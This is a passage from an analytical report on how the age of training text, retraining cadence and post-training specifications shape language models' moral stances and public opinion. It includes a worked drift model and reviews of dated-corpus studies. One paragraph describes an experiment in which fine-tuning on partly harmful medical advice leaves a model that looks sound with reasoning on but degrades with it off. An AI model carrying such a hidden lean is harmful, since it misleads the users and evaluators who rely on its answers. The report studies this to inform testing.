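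For a stance that the document settles, the relevant age is the time since its authors last reconsidered that passage. The document's revision date can mislead in the same way as a data cutoff. Suppose a company wrote a specification in 2005 that told its model to describe marriage as a union between a man and a woman, then revised the document every year without looking at that passage. In 2015 the specification would carry a current date, but its position on marriage would be ten years old.

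A document like this can be the anchor that advocates of cautious retraining want. The developer trains each new model towards the same written positions, however much text influenced by earlier models enters the corpus, and this limits how far the new model's stances can move. The 2005 passage on marriage would be a very effective anchor, so it would also cause moral stagnation if enough people relied on the model.

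Developers can reduce this problem by writing rules that don't name a stance, such as a rule that the model should be even-handed on contested questions. Such a rule goes out of date more slowly, but it still needs updating because the set of contested questions changes. Few people today would want a chatbot to give equal time to both sides on interracial marriage, though Americans once argued about it fiercely. A developer eventually has to decide when a question stops or starts counting as contested. If the developer leaves that judgment to the model, the answer may depend on how people argued in its pretraining text, which would make the age of that text matter again.

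An even-handed model can also influence opinion. If 60% of the public supports something, a model that presents the two sides as equally strong may nudge opinion towards an even split, much as Hardt's penalty did.

### A few authors and many questions

Very few people write a specification, compared with the millions who wrote the text in a pretraining corpus. Solaiman and Dennison saw this problem in their own work, where two researchers chose the positions and one hired writer put them into words. They described the positions as reflecting "one cultural lens", shaped by American law and industry, and argued that the power to decide how models should behave "cannot rest in any one entity".

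Suppose a revision of the document raises a popular model's support for assisted dying from 50% to 70%, and some users change their minds as a result. This drift doesn't require any influenced text. It needn't be runaway, because the document doesn't change until its authors revise it again. But if they later see that public support has risen and revise the document to match, they are treating a change that their earlier revision helped cause as evidence for the new one.

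A defender can reply that people can read a published rule and object to it, which they can't easily do with a slight bias spread across trillions of words. I think this is a real advantage of written rules, but it covers only part of post-training, because the example answers and ratings often stay private. Solaiman and Dennison couldn't publish 70 of their 80 questions, or the answers to them, because of OpenAI's data policy.

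Because fine-tuning is easy, old copies of open-weight models also don't have to keep their old stances. An owner may need only a few dozen good examples to bring a copy's stance on marriage up to date. An owner who prefers the stances of 2005 could restore them just as easily.

Finally, no specification or set of examples covers every moral question people ask. Someone might ask whether to lend money to a brother who gambles, or whether to tell a dying friend a painful truth. Post-training may shape the answers indirectly, but the model still has to draw on what it learned about money, family and honesty in pretraining. Bhatia and colleagues also found that DPO strengthened stances the model already tended to take, but on immigration moved it only part of the way towards a stance it rarely took. If supervised fine-tuning depends on pretraining in a similar way, older pretraining text could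 still affect how far a developer's examples move the model.

A lean from older text may also be hard to detect. Kaplan fine-tuned a small reasoning model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice and varied how much of it was subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the model's answers looked no worse than after training on correct advice, even when three quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning off, its answers got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. This lean came from fine-tuning, so the experiment doesn't show that leans from pretraining persist in the same way, but it does show that good answers in one setting aren't enough to rule them out. A developer who had corrected a model's stance on same-sex marriage would need to test it with reasoning on and off, and in tasks such as drafting a wedding speech, before concluding that the older text no longer affected it.

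## A worked model of update timing, data age and drift

A small model allows a rough comparison of the changes that the four views recommend. The model is an illustration made for this report, not a published result, and several of its numbers are guesses.

Let h be the public's stance on some question, as a percentage in favour, and m the stance of the language model that people use. Two things change h each year. It moves by r points on its own, because of people's experiences and arguments, and it closes a fraction k of its gap to the model:

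yearly change in h = r + k × (m − h)

The examples below use r = 1.5 and k = 0.1. If 60% of the public supports same-sex marriage and the model's answers reflect 50% support, people's own movement adds 1.5 points in a year and the model's influence subtracts 1 point, so support rises by half a point.

### How fast opinion moves

The value of r, 1.5 points a year, is based on polls about same-sex marriage. Gallup (2026) found 27% support in 1996, a peak of 71% in 2022 and 2023, and 65% in May 2026. Support therefore rose by 1.7 points a year up to 2022 and by 1.3 points a year over the full thirty years, and r lies between the two. The rate up to 2022 is the better guide to how people's views change on their own, because that period ended before ChatGPT was released.

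Short stretches of the series are much less reliable. Polls put support at 28% in March 2005 and 39% six weeks later, but support can't have risen that much in that time. Over 26 years, a ten-point error at one end changes the slope by only 0.4 points a year.

Still, r clearly isn't constant. Since 2022 support has fallen by 1.5 points a year, which Fortune (2026) attributes mostly to a drop among Republicans. The share of Americans who find changing one's gender morally acceptable also fell, from 46% in 2021 to 38% in 2026, so r for that question is about −1.6. The model works the same way when r is negative, and it doesn't define either direction as progress.

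### How old a stance is

The other important quantity is A, the mean age of the model's stance:

A = average age of the text + delay from cutoff to release + half the service life

The mean age includes half the service life because, with even use, the average conversation comes halfway through it. Engineers use the same reasoning for sensor readings that arrive at intervals, and *Age of Information* (Yates, Sun and colleagues, 2020) gives the general formula. It shows that irregular updates produce a higher mean age than regular ones with the same average service life. If a developer replaces models alternately after 2 and 22 months, the average service life is a year, but it adds ten months to the mean age instead of six, because most use falls in the 22-month periods.

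This example uses a delay of nine months (0.75 years) and a service life of one year, which is roughly what recent models have. The average age of the text is less certain because developers don't publish it. Five years is a reasonable guess, though it may be low.

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) estimated the age of pages in C4, a corpus made from a single web crawl in April 2019, by looking up when the Internet Archive had first recorded a random sample of a million of their addresses. About 92% dated from 2011 or later, and a long tail was 10 to 20 years old. If the 92% were spread evenly over those years, the average age of the whole sample would be close to five years. The Archive often finds a page months after someone writes it, which makes the text look younger than it is, but an old address may also hold newer text, which makes the text look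 older.

C4 comes from one crawl, whereas developers usually combine many. *TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025) built a corpus from 114 crawls made between May 2013 and July 2024. Text drawn evenly from that span would come from crawls that were 5.6 years old on average in July 2024, and the pages would be older still. If the crawls are about five years old and the pages were about five years old when crawled, the text is about ten years old.

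A late cutoff does little to prevent this. According to *Dated Data* (2024), the RedPajamas corpus includes a 2023 copy of Wikipedia, but over 80% of its Wikipedia articles are earlier versions from web crawls. The model trained on it predicted mid-2019 versions best.

### A frozen model stops change

If the developer never replaces the model, m stays fixed. The public keeps moving until the model's pull, k × (h − m), equals r, the public's own rate of movement. The public then stops r/k, or 15 points, beyond the model.

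Suppose the public and the model both start at 40% support for same-sex marriage. Public support then rises toward 55% and levels off there, closing half of the remaining gap about every seven years. Without the model, it would have reached 55% after ten years and kept rising. Falling support stalls in the same way. With a model frozen at 46% acceptance of changing one's gender, public acceptance would stop falling at 30%.

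The 15 points are measured from the model's stance, though, and a new model is already behind the public. With text five years old and a nine-month delay, it reflects opinion from almost six years before its release. If support had been rising by 1.5 points a year and stood at 40% at release, the model would reflect support of about 31%. Public support would then stall at 46%, nearly nine points lower than if the model had matched current opinion at release.

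### Retraining slows change

With regular retraining, the model follows the public at a distance. If opinion rises steadily by s points a year, a stance that is A years old is sA points behind. (Text of many different ages gives the same answer as text that is all A years old, as long as the rise is steady.) The model's pull therefore takes ksA points a year off people's own movement:

s = r − ksA

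which gives

s = r / (1 + kA)

If the text is five years old, A is 5 + 0.75 + 0.5 = 6.25 years and opinion rises by 0.92 points a year. That is almost 40% slower than it would be without models, though opinion never stalls. The table compares the possible outcomes when support starts at 40%.

| Years later | No models | Frozen model, text 5 years old | Yearly retraining, text 5 years old | Yearly retraining, text 1 year old |
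|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55% | 44% | 49% | 52% |
| 20 | 70% | 46% | 58% | 64% |
| 30 | 85% | 46% | 67% | 77% |

So retraining makes a big difference compared with never retraining. But once a developer replaces its model every year, replacing it more often achieves very little, because only half a year of the 6.25 years comes from service life. The next table shows the effect of changing one thing at a time.

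| Change | Mean age of the stance (years) | Speed of change (points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the model every five years | 8.25 | 0.82 |
| Replace it every year (the starting case) | 6.25 | 0.92 |
| Replace it every six months | 6 | 0.94 |
| Replace it every day | 5.75 | 0.95 |
| Yearly, but release it on the day of its cutoff | 5.5 | 0.97 |
| Yearly, on an even mix of the last five years' text | 3.75 | 1.09 |
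| Yearly, on text that is one year old on average | 2.25 | 1.22 |

Retraining every day and releasing each model instantly would raise the speed to only 1 point a year, because the text would still be five years old on average. Reducing that average age to one year raises the speed by about 20 times as much as halving the service life does.

Delays can also easily cancel the gain from retraining more often. Halving the service life from a year to six months cuts the mean age by three months, but that gain would disappear if the busier schedule made each model wait three months longer for safety testing. Yates and colleagues describe a similar effect in computer networks, where sending updates as fast as possible can leave the receiver with older information because the updates queue up.

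### What it takes to make the text younger

Recency weighting is the most powerful of the three timing levers in this model, but reaching an average text age of one year requires extreme weighting. If the supply of text were even over time, the developer would have to halve the weight of text for roughly every eight months of age. Text written more than five years before the cutoff would then make up less than 1% of training. Almost all the books, essays and court rulings a language model learns from would get close to no weight, including most of the arguments on both sides of old moral disputes.

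Milder versions raise the average age of the training text less. An even mix of text from the last five years has an average age of 2.5 years. A developer could also give half the training to the newest month and spread the rest evenly over eleven years, which gives an average age of about 2.8 years and still includes text from the whole period.

Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, compared training on the last five years of web text with training on all years up to the same cutoff. They measured how well each model predicted text from the following year. The five-year models usually did better on general web pages and medical abstracts, but showed no clear difference on scientific papers from arXiv. Thomas and colleagues suggest keeping old text but sampling it less often the older it gets.

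Newer text also helped when it came last. When finished models were given a small amount of extra training on text from a single year, text from the current year always worked better than text that was five years old. A developer might therefore make a model's stance reflect newer text by choosing the text it trains on last, without rebalancing the entire corpus. In the worked model, A would then have to weight each text by its influence on the stance, not by its share of the corpus.

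Li and colleagues updated models month by month as new web crawls came in. Models trained only on the new text got markedly worse at predicting older web pages, and the best remedy was to keep mixing old text back in. Old text helped with mathematics but hurt with fast-moving subjects such as programming questions on Stack Overflow. For morality, a developer might similarly want recent text about digital minds and older text about promises and honesty.

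Their method, which updates an existing model with a mix of old and new text, performed almost as well as retraining from scratch every two years and used 2.6 times less computing power. Cost may therefore stop being the main limit on how often developers retrain, although the worked model suggests that changing the mix would be a better use of their money than retraining more often.

These experiments all measured how well models predict text. They did not test whether newer text also gives a model newer moral stances, which the formula assumes.

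Thomas and colleagues also found that a developer needs recent tests to choose a good mix. Testing both models on text from the latest year identified the better one 97% of the time. On general web pages, testing on five-year-old text was barely better than chance. For moral stances, the latest opinion poll could serve as the recent test.

### When every model leans the same way

So far each model has reproduced the opinion in its text. But post-training can shift a stance, as can small distortions in pretraining. Suppose each new model stands b = 10 points above the opinion in its text. The speed of change becomes:

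s = (r + kb) / (1 + kA)

The lean therefore adds kb / (1 + kA) points a year, which is 0.62 when the text is five years old. This is easiest to see on a question where opinion would otherwise not change (r = 0).

| Years later | Drift with a frozen model | Drift with yearly retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 points | 7 points |
| 20 | 9 points | 13 points |
| 30 | 9.5 points | 19 points |

A frozen model can never add more than 10 points of drift, because people stop moving once they reach the model's position. With retraining, the next model learns from a public that has already moved, so its position is 10 points further on and it pulls people further. This drift is runaway because each round adds to the total, but it grows at a steady speed. The two cases look much the same for the first decade, so researchers couldn't distinguish them with an early survey.

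Every change that reduces moral stagnation also speeds up this drift. With text one year old, the lean adds 0.82 points a year instead of 0.62. This is an argument for cautious retraining, but waiting is a poor remedy, because the developer would have to keep each model in service for more than 30 years to halve the drift through timing alone. Halving the lean from 10 points to 5 in post-training would halve the drift immediately.

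A lean can also hide stagnation. On same-sex marriage, where r is 1.5, a lean of 10 points in favour brings the speed of change to 1.54 points a year, almost the same as without any models. A pollster would notice nothing unusual, even though two large influences were cancelling each other out. They cancel exactly when the lean equals rA, or 9.4 points. If the lean were 10 points against, support would rise by only 0.31 points a year, and a lean of more than 15 points against would make support fall.

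### When models exaggerate

A constant lean pushes every question the same way. Models might instead exaggerate whichever view is ahead, for instance because they give the most common answer more often than people do. Suppose a model multiplies the public's distance from an even split by 1 + g:

m − 50 = (1 + g) × (public stance in the text − 50)

With g = 0.25, a public at 60% produces a model at 62.5%. If the developer trained each new model only after the public had fully moved to the previous model's position, the next two models would stand at 65.6% and 69.5%. This drift accelerates and resembles Hardt's recursion with a β above 1.

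No retraining schedule prevents the runaway, because each round multiplies the distance from 50% by more than 1, however long the round takes. On a question where opinion wouldn't move by itself, that distance doubles about every 48 years with yearly retraining on text five years old. Retraining only once a decade lengthens the doubling time to about 63 years, while yearly retraining on text one year old shortens it to 35. The developer can avoid the runaway only by never retraining again, which brings back the stall.

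Exaggeration can also outweigh people's own movement. If r is 0.1 points a year in favour, a stance rises if it starts above 46%, but below that it falls towards zero because the exaggerated opposition has a larger effect than experience.

An anchor can stop this. Let it determine a share a of the model's stance. The part that follows the public then multiplies its distance from the middle by (1 − a)(1 + g), which is below 1 if:

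a > g / (1 + g)

For g = 0.25, the anchor's share has to exceed 20%. But the anchor also causes a new stall. The table shows where support for same-sex marriage would end up if r is 1.5 and support in the anchor is 40%.

| Anchor's share of the stance | Support stalls at |
|---|---|
| 30% | no stall below 100% |
| 40% | 94% |
| 60% | 68% |
| 80% | 59% |
| 100% (the same as a frozen model) | 55% |

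An anchor share just above the threshold does very little to limit drift. On a question where the public and the anchor both start at 60% support and r is zero, support settles at 90% with a 25% anchor share and at 66% with a 40% share. Developers would therefore want a share well above the threshold, but a larger share also brings the stall closer on questions where people are changing their minds.

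Updating the anchor to match the latest polls doesn't remove this trade-off, because the polls reflect the models' influence. If polls determine half the stance, the exaggeration falls from 25% to 12.5%, which slows the runaway drift but doesn't stop it.

An anchor that moves with *independent* opinion works better. Suppose the models don't exaggerate, and half of what determines their stance is independent human text, with the same average age as the rest. The public would fall further behind its natural path every year without this text, but with it the shortfall levels off at about 19 points and change returns to its full speed. If only a tenth of the stance came from independent text, the shortfall would level off at 94 points, which is too large for the anchor to be of any help on a percentage scale.

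### Where other assumptions would change the result

The stall with a frozen model depends on the assumption that people's own push stays the same however far they fall behind. In the equations of Tomašev and colleagues, social conditions pull harder on people whose values lag further. Freezing the assistant in those equations slows the movement of values to a third of its normal speed with the default settings, but never stops it. In the lock-in model of Qiu and colleagues, people's own evidence eventually outweighs a frozen model's answer, which would correspond to a k that shrinks over the years. If either model describes people better, the 15-point limit is too pessimistic.

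The formula for retraining assumes a steady trend, but support for same-sex marriage has gone from rising to falling. A model that averaged Gallup's yearly figures from 2015 to 2025 would put support at about 66%, one point from the public's level in May 2026. Its stance would look current even though its text was years old. If support keeps falling, the old text will start to keep the model's figure above the public's.

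The corpus in this model also contains only people's views. If earlier language models wrote half of it, each new one would get half its stance from a predecessor that was already behind, and the effective age would double to 12.5 years. Opinion would then rise by 0.67 points a year instead of 0.92.

The worked model includes only one AI, but people use many. If a frozen model handles some conversations and up-to-date models handle the rest, the frozen one pulls views back toward its own stance. When it handles half of all conversations, views stall 30 points beyond that stance. When it handles a tenth, the stall point is 150 points beyond, which views never reach. Old copies of open-weight models would therefore have to be very popular to stop moral change on their own.

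The worked model also treats the public as a single group, and an average can hide large differences between groups. In May 2026, 87% of Democrats but only 37% of Republicans supported same-sex marriage, and Gallup had recorded Republican support of 55% as recently as 2022. A language model that answered everyone at 65% would pull Republicans up by 2.8 points a year and Democrats down by 2.2. The national figure would barely move, but one group might call the change drift and the other might call it stagnation.

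A divided public could also make cadence matter more, as it does in the two-group model of Acemoglu and colleagues. In that model, if two thirds of people belong to the majority and both groups rely on the AI equally, giving the majority more than 80% of the training weight always makes learning worse than having no AI, and the damage grows as the groups become more separate. Recency weighting could change the groups' weights by accident, for example if one group writes more of the newest text.

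Finally, k, b and g are guesses, and k matters most. This table keeps text five years old, yearly retraining and a 10-point lean.

| k | Distance to the stall with a frozen model | Speed of change with retraining, no lean | Speed added by the lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 150 points | 1.41 | 0.09 |
| 0.05 | 30 points | 1.14 | 0.38 |
| 0.1 | 15 points | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| 0.3 | 5 points | 0.52 | 1.04 |

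If k is 0.01, opinion would reach the end of the percentage scale before a frozen model stopped it, and retraining on old text would slow change by only 6%. If k is 0.3, a frozen model would stop opinion almost immediately, and even with yearly retraining opinion would change at only a third of its natural speed. Halving the models' influence on people would have the same effect as halving the age of the models' stances, as in the lag formula of Tomašev and colleagues.

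## Evidence on whether older training text gives older stances

The worked model assumes that a language model's stances are as old as its training text. The argument for frequent retraining depends on this being roughly true, but people who focus on post-training expect the age of the text to matter much less.

A good test would be to train copies of one model design on text ending in different years, give every copy the same post-training, and ask them all the same moral questions. Some researchers have started with the extreme case of models trained on almost no modern text.

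### Models that have read only old text

Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford released talkie-1930 in 2026. It has 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens of English published before 1930, including books, newspapers, patents and case law. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, compared its moral verdicts with those of GPT-5.5 on twelve subjects:

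- married women's paid work, and women in high political office
- contraception, abortion and euthanasia
- sex before marriage, same-sex relations and interracial marriage
- the death penalty, and spanking children
- police permits for buying guns
- employing an openly gay teacher

The researchers turned questions from old polls into unfinished sentences, such as "Striking or spanking a child who misbehaves is". Each model completed each sentence 25 times, and the researchers generally counted the most frequent stance as its answer. The two models gave opposite answers on ten of the twelve subjects. For example, talkie's answers described spanking as "justifiable" and interracial marriage as "unsuccessful".

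The choice of questions makes the gap look larger than it would on moral questions in general. Yakura and colleagues wanted contested subjects, and they drew four of their twelve questions from a list of survey questions on which opinion had shifted especially far. GPT-5.5 avoided taking a side in 94 of 300 trial answers, so the researchers made it choose between two sides.

It is less clear that talkie's verdicts match those of people in 1930, when nobody was running polls on these subjects. Yakura and colleagues compared eight of the verdicts with the oldest available Gallup results, and talkie agreed with the majority on five. Random guessing would do at least that well more than a third of the time. Without abortion, where the old poll question was about a specific case, talkie agreed on five of seven, which guessing would match or beat nearly a quarter of the time. Some disagreement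 is to be expected, because the polls came up to four decades after talkie's text ends. The people whose writing survives from before 1930 were also more literate and better connected than most.

The two models differ in size, ability and later training as well as in the date of their text, as Yakura and colleagues acknowledge. The paper describes talkie as instruction-tuned in the main text but as having no instruction tuning in an appendix. This inconsistency matters because post-training with feedback from a modern AI can bring modern habits into a model trained on old text.

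The talkie model has a twin with the same architecture and training budget, trained on modern web text. Asking both models the twelve questions would be a much better test, and Yakura and colleagues suggest a comparison of this kind. Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Chronologic*, have already compared the two on 866 questions about English-language writing from 1831 to 1930. On choosing the missing words in a passage from the period, talkie was right 39.5% of the time and its twin 18.2%. On choosing a passage that a writer of a given background might have produced, the scores were 24.9% and 13.6%.

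So a model trained on older text does favor older writing, even when little else differs. Some of the questions involve attitudes, such as what a Quaker magazine of the 1860s might have said about the treatment of Native Americans. But the scores combine attitudes with style and knowledge, so we can't tell from them how much of the difference is moral.

Yakura and colleagues chose their twelve topics for an experiment in which 240 adults in the United States and Britain chatted with either talkie or GPT-5.5 and guessed its verdicts. Those who got talkie lowered their rating of how much people a century ago valued being kind and honest, from 5.49 to 4.66 on a seven-point scale. Their rating of people today didn't change, and they reported rethinking their own values about as much as the GPT-5.5 group did. But they knew they were talking to a model from 1930, whereas users of an ageing chatbot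 usually aren't warned of its age.

### The 1913 and 1918 models

*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 7.24 billion parameters, trained on 54 billion tokens of English text from 1700 to 1913. Nearly 98% of the text comes from Harvard Library's digitized books, and most of it dates from 1800 to 1900. The 1913 in the name is therefore the date of the newest text, and a typical page is several decades older. If the model has the moral outlook of any period, that period may well be the mid-nineteenth century.

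Newer text also got into the corpus by accident. For long-running journals, the library's catalogue sometimes gives the year the series began, so some later volumes passed the date filter. These gave the model information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues warn that later social values may have leaked in too. Those would be harder to detect than a law with a known date, because researchers would have to interpret the model's answers on topics such as women's education.

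They also worried that using a modern chatbot's example answers in post-training would teach the model modern attitudes as well as politeness. So they built every example answer out of words from a single passage written before 1913, plus a short list of words such as "the" and "this".

For *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) trained much smaller models (47 to 349 million parameters) on about 3.1 billion words of Polish from 1800 to 1918. He warns that they reproduce the prejudices of the period, including antisemitic statements. The models only continue text and had no post-training that might suppress such statements.

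Luo and colleagues mainly tested language skills and knowledge of events, and Kocur tested vocabulary and spelling. Neither measured how often a model takes a given moral stance, so their work shows that such models can be built, but not how closely the models' stances follow the date of the text.

### From a century to two years

A comparison of texts written a century apart is weak evidence about the effect of a cutoff that is two years old. In the worked model, opinion on same-sex marriage changes by 1.5 points a year, or three points in two years. A share based on 25 answers is typically off by about ten points, and researchers would need about 4,000 answers from each model to have a good chance of detecting a three-point difference. Collecting that many is affordable, but small changes in the wording of the question could easily affect the answers more than the two-year gap does.

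Counting how often stances fall on opposite sides, as Yakura and colleagues did, would reveal little here. A model changes sides only when its support crosses 50%, so two models with cutoffs two years apart would take the same side on almost every item even if the level of support had changed on all of them.

The training texts of successive models also overlap. A model with a 1930 cutoff shares almost no text with GPT-5.5. But if a developer's text is spread evenly over the ten years before the cutoff, moving the cutoff forward by two years replaces only a fifth of it. The new model would still learn its stances mostly from text that the previous model was trained on.

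Suitable models for a finer test already exist. Kocur describes ChronoGPT, a series with a version for every year from 1999 to 2024, each trained only on text available by then, and TiMaGPT, which has twelve versions with cutoffs from 2011 to 2022. Their developers wanted forecasting models whose training text couldn't include the outcome. Support for same-sex marriage rose steeply over most of those years, so if models' stances follow their training text, support should rise clearly across the ChronoGPT series. The models are small and may answer moral questions badly, but researchers could instead measure the probability each model assigns to sentences for and against same-sex marriage.

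### How well models know that opinion has changed

Saha, Khurana and colleagues (2026), in *ChronoCulture*, tested whether models can tell how public opinion differed between two years. They assembled 10,360 pairs of survey results from 72 countries. Each pair contains one country's answers to one question in two different years between 1985 and 2022. The researchers then asked six models, separately for each year, what percentage of people had chosen each answer.

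To compare two sets of answers, they calculated how far people would have to move along the answer scale to turn one set into the other. On a yes-or-no question, this is the change in the percentage saying yes. When there are more than two possible answers, it also counts how many steps people would have to move. In Bangladesh, the share who thought army rule was "very bad" fell from 70% in 1996 to 39% in 2018. Counting the moves between all four answers gives a distance of about 25 points, where 100 would mean everyone had moved from one end of the scale to the other.

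| Size of the change in opinion | Distance | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | up to 3 points | 2,607 |
| Moderate | 3 to 10 points | 5,535 |
| Strong | 10 to 20 points | 1,828 |
| Very strong | 20 points or more | 390 |

Saha and colleagues wanted to avoid mistaking a model's lack of information about a country for a lack of information about change over time. For each model, they therefore dropped the quarter of question-and-country combinations on which it did worst when the prompt didn't name a year.

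On the remaining pairs where opinion had changed by more than three points, both of a model's predictions were closer to the same one of the two surveys in 80% to 87% of cases, depending on the model. Each prediction was closer to the survey from its own year in only 9% to 15% of cases. For example, if support for same-sex marriage was 40% in 2005 and 60% in 2015, a model that predicted 52% for 2005 and 57% for 2015 would be closer to the 2015 survey both times. It would correctly predict that support rose, but by only five points instead of twenty.

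Underestimates like this were typical. When opinion had changed more, the models more often predicted the right direction but a smaller fraction of the change. The two predictions were identical for 10% to 56% of the pairs where opinion had changed, depending on the model. The models also predicted noticeable change in about a third of the pairs where opinion had hardly changed.

For the larger changes, the models got the direction right 82% to 94% of the time on family and life priorities, but only about half the time on democracy and social inequality. They also did better for Western countries than for the Middle East, North Africa and South and Southeast Asia. A model may therefore represent past views on marriage in the United States more accurately than past views on most moral questions in most places.

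Naming the year in the question did little to improve predictions overall. Compared with naming no year, it brought them closer to the survey in 20% to 44% of cases and moved them further away about as often. But when opinion had changed very strongly, naming the older year helped all six models on average. So the models have learned something about older opinion, but naming the year gets them to use it only when opinion has since changed a lot.

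ChronoCulture tests whether a model can predict public opinion, which can differ from the stances the model expresses. A model might correctly estimate that 65% of Americans support same-sex marriage and still express support in 95% of its own answers, or refuse to answer. After pretraining alone, a model's predictions and stances are closely related, because the model only predicts what people would write, but post-training can weaken that relationship. The results are therefore better evidence of what models learn about a society in pretraining than of the opinions they pass on to users.

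The benchmark also can't say much about short intervals. Two years of change in support for same-sex marriage would fall in its "stable" category.

### Which year's public a model resembles

When Saha and colleagues named no year, the models' answers were closer to the newest survey than to any older one in 46% to 48% of cases. This does not show that models mostly reflect the past, because the figure has to be compared with chance. A random guess would pick the newest survey half the time if a question has two surveys in a country, and a quarter of the time if it has four. The figure could therefore mean anything from no preference for recent opinion to a moderate one.

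The similarity between the six models' results is more informative, because they include both GPT-4o from 2024 and GPT-5.4 from 2026. If newer training text steadily updated a model's picture of public opinion, the newer models should match the newest survey more often. The six models' match rates span only two percentage points, which leaves little room for such an effect. However, all the surveys date from 2022 or earlier, so a model that had learned about opinion in 2025 would not score higher for it.

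Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) report a more favourable result in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*. They compared models ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 with the last three rounds of the World Values Survey, which asks people in dozens of countries about subjects such as religion, politics and ethics. On 75 questions common to all three rounds, the models' answers were closest to those from the most recent round, which ran from about 2017 to 2022.

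Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, point out that this result covers only five countries whose opinions the models already matched well. Their broader test covered four models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and 40 countries, each surveyed at least three times between about 1999 and 2023. They used ten standard survey indicators, on topics such as religious faith, obedience in children and national pride, to place each country on a map with two axes. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from concern with economic and physical security to concern with tolerance and self-expression.

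The models put most countries close to, but several years behind, their latest surveyed position when the question didn't mention a year. When Daryani and colleagues named years, the models showed only part of the real change in values, and showed some change where little had happened. They also rarely reproduced reversals, in which a country's values move back towards an earlier position. Such models might overestimate support for same-sex marriage in the United States now that it is falling.

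A language model that is several years behind the latest survey can be much further behind its own training cutoff. For example, if a country was last surveyed in 2018 and the model is five years behind that survey, it resembles the public of 2013. For Claude Opus 4.8, whose cutoff is January 2026, that would be a lag of about thirteen years. If lags like this are common, either the average text age of five years guessed in the worked model is too low, or old text influences the language model more than its share of the training text would suggest.

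However, part of the lag could come from the method. A model can match the newest survey or an older one, but never a later one, so random errors in its answers will tend to make its stances look older than they are. The same applies to the closest matches in ChronoCulture. A fairer check would be to wait for the next round of the World Values Survey and see whether models released before it had already moved towards its results.

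### Experiments that change the age of the text

*When More Data Is Not Enough* comes closer to the test described at the start. It further pretrains separate copies of BERT, a small language model that Google released in 2018, each on English text from a single decade between the 1910s and the 2010s. It compares these models with a 1950s survey of attitudes to gender and with the numbers of men and women in different occupations.

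In the study, the model that best matches a decade's survey isn't necessarily the one trained on that decade's text, though it should be if stances simply followed text. Alignment rises and falls over the century, and the text seems to reflect major social and political events only after a delay. The models' fit with occupational figures follows almost the same curve whether the figures are from the 1950s, the 1970s or the 1990s, which suggests that the models learned lasting patterns in who does which job more than the attitudes of a particular decade.

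Other BERT models in the study were trained on growing collections that started with text from the 1950s and added a decade at a time. They showed much the same changes as the single-decade models, but later. The worked model would predict this delay, since old text that stays in the corpus slows the change in the average. This is encouraging for recency weighting, but BERT had already been trained on modern text before the study. The study also measures associations with gender, so its results may not carry over to a chatbot's answers about abortion or euthanasia.

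ProgressGym also varied the age of its text and measured its models' values, but in steps of a century. Its models gave similar answers on some groups of questions. So in both experiments that start from one model and vary the text, the model's values follow the date of the text only loosely.

One possible reason is that moral text doesn't go out of date the way factual text does. When a country elects a new president, later articles contradict earlier ones, and a model has to learn the change to predict them well. Later events don't prove a 1995 essay against same-sex marriage wrong in the same way. Training still rewards the model for predicting the essay, so it can keep shaping the model's stance long after most people have stopped agreeing with it.

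A model's *effective cutoff* is the date of the text it knows best, such as mid-2019 for the model in *Dated Data* that had learned mostly from old copies of Wikipedia. Researchers measure it with dated articles or events, so a model could have an effective cutoff of 2025 and still have the moral outlook of 2015. Researchers therefore need to date a model's stances separately. They could ask it many questions that pollsters track and find the year whose polls best match its answers.

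### A misleading decline in hate-speech detection

Tests of hate speech detection may also show whether stances age, because new insults appear and people's sense of what is offensive changes. In *Hatevolution*, Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025) had 20 models classify Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022, and most were worse at recognising hateful posts from later years. GPT-4o's score on hateful posts fell from 0.76 to 0.60, where 1 is perfect, even though its training text runs to October 2023. Di Bonaventura and colleagues suggest that models rely too much on older meanings of words such as "gammon", which used to mean ham and became a political insult in Britain.

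Hateful posts also became rarer in this dataset, which weakens the evidence that a late cutoff doesn't make a model current. One small model, which never identified a hateful post, scored 0.67 on harmless posts in 2017 and 0.83 in 2022. If it called every post harmless, the hateful share must have fallen from about half to under a third. When hateful posts are rarer, a larger share of the posts a model flags are harmless ones flagged by mistake, which lowers its score for hateful posts. GPT-4o's score would have fallen to about 0.63 even if its error rates had stayed the same, so most of the decline isn't evidence about the age of its training text.

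### Recency weighting and continued pretraining

In experiments by Thomas and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, which the worked model drew on, favouring recent text and continuing to pretrain on it helped models predict new text. But an earlier study of eight tasks by Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2022), which Kocur cites, found that continued pretraining recovered only part of the performance lost when a model is used on text from another period.

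None of these experiments varied the weight of recent text and then measured moral stances. The BERT study varied which decades of text a model was trained on and whether earlier decades were kept, but not the weight of each decade. So the worked model's largest gain, which comes from more recent text, remains untested.

Researchers could run the missing experiment with a small model. They could train three copies on the same amount of text with the same cutoff: one on all years in their natural proportions, one with extra recent text throughout training, and one with the extra recent text only at the end. After identical post-training, they could ask each copy about issues on which public support has risen, fallen or stayed the same. The issues on which support fell are important because, without them, a method that merely made the model more liberal might look like one that made it more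 current.

A second version of each copy, without post-training, would show whether post-training removes the difference.

### Web search as a substitute for retraining

Web search can give an old model newer facts, including the latest polls, but it is less clear how much those facts change its other answers.

An experiment by Liu and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much it helps to put information in the prompt. They told models to answer as a member of a given country, and in a second condition they also supplied that country's real survey results for five questions. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the population, the extra results raised the average score for China from 0.836 to 0.860 but made no real difference for Germany (0.861 without them and 0.858 with them). Up-to-date survey results can therefore improve a model's estimate of opinion on related questions, but not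 for every country.

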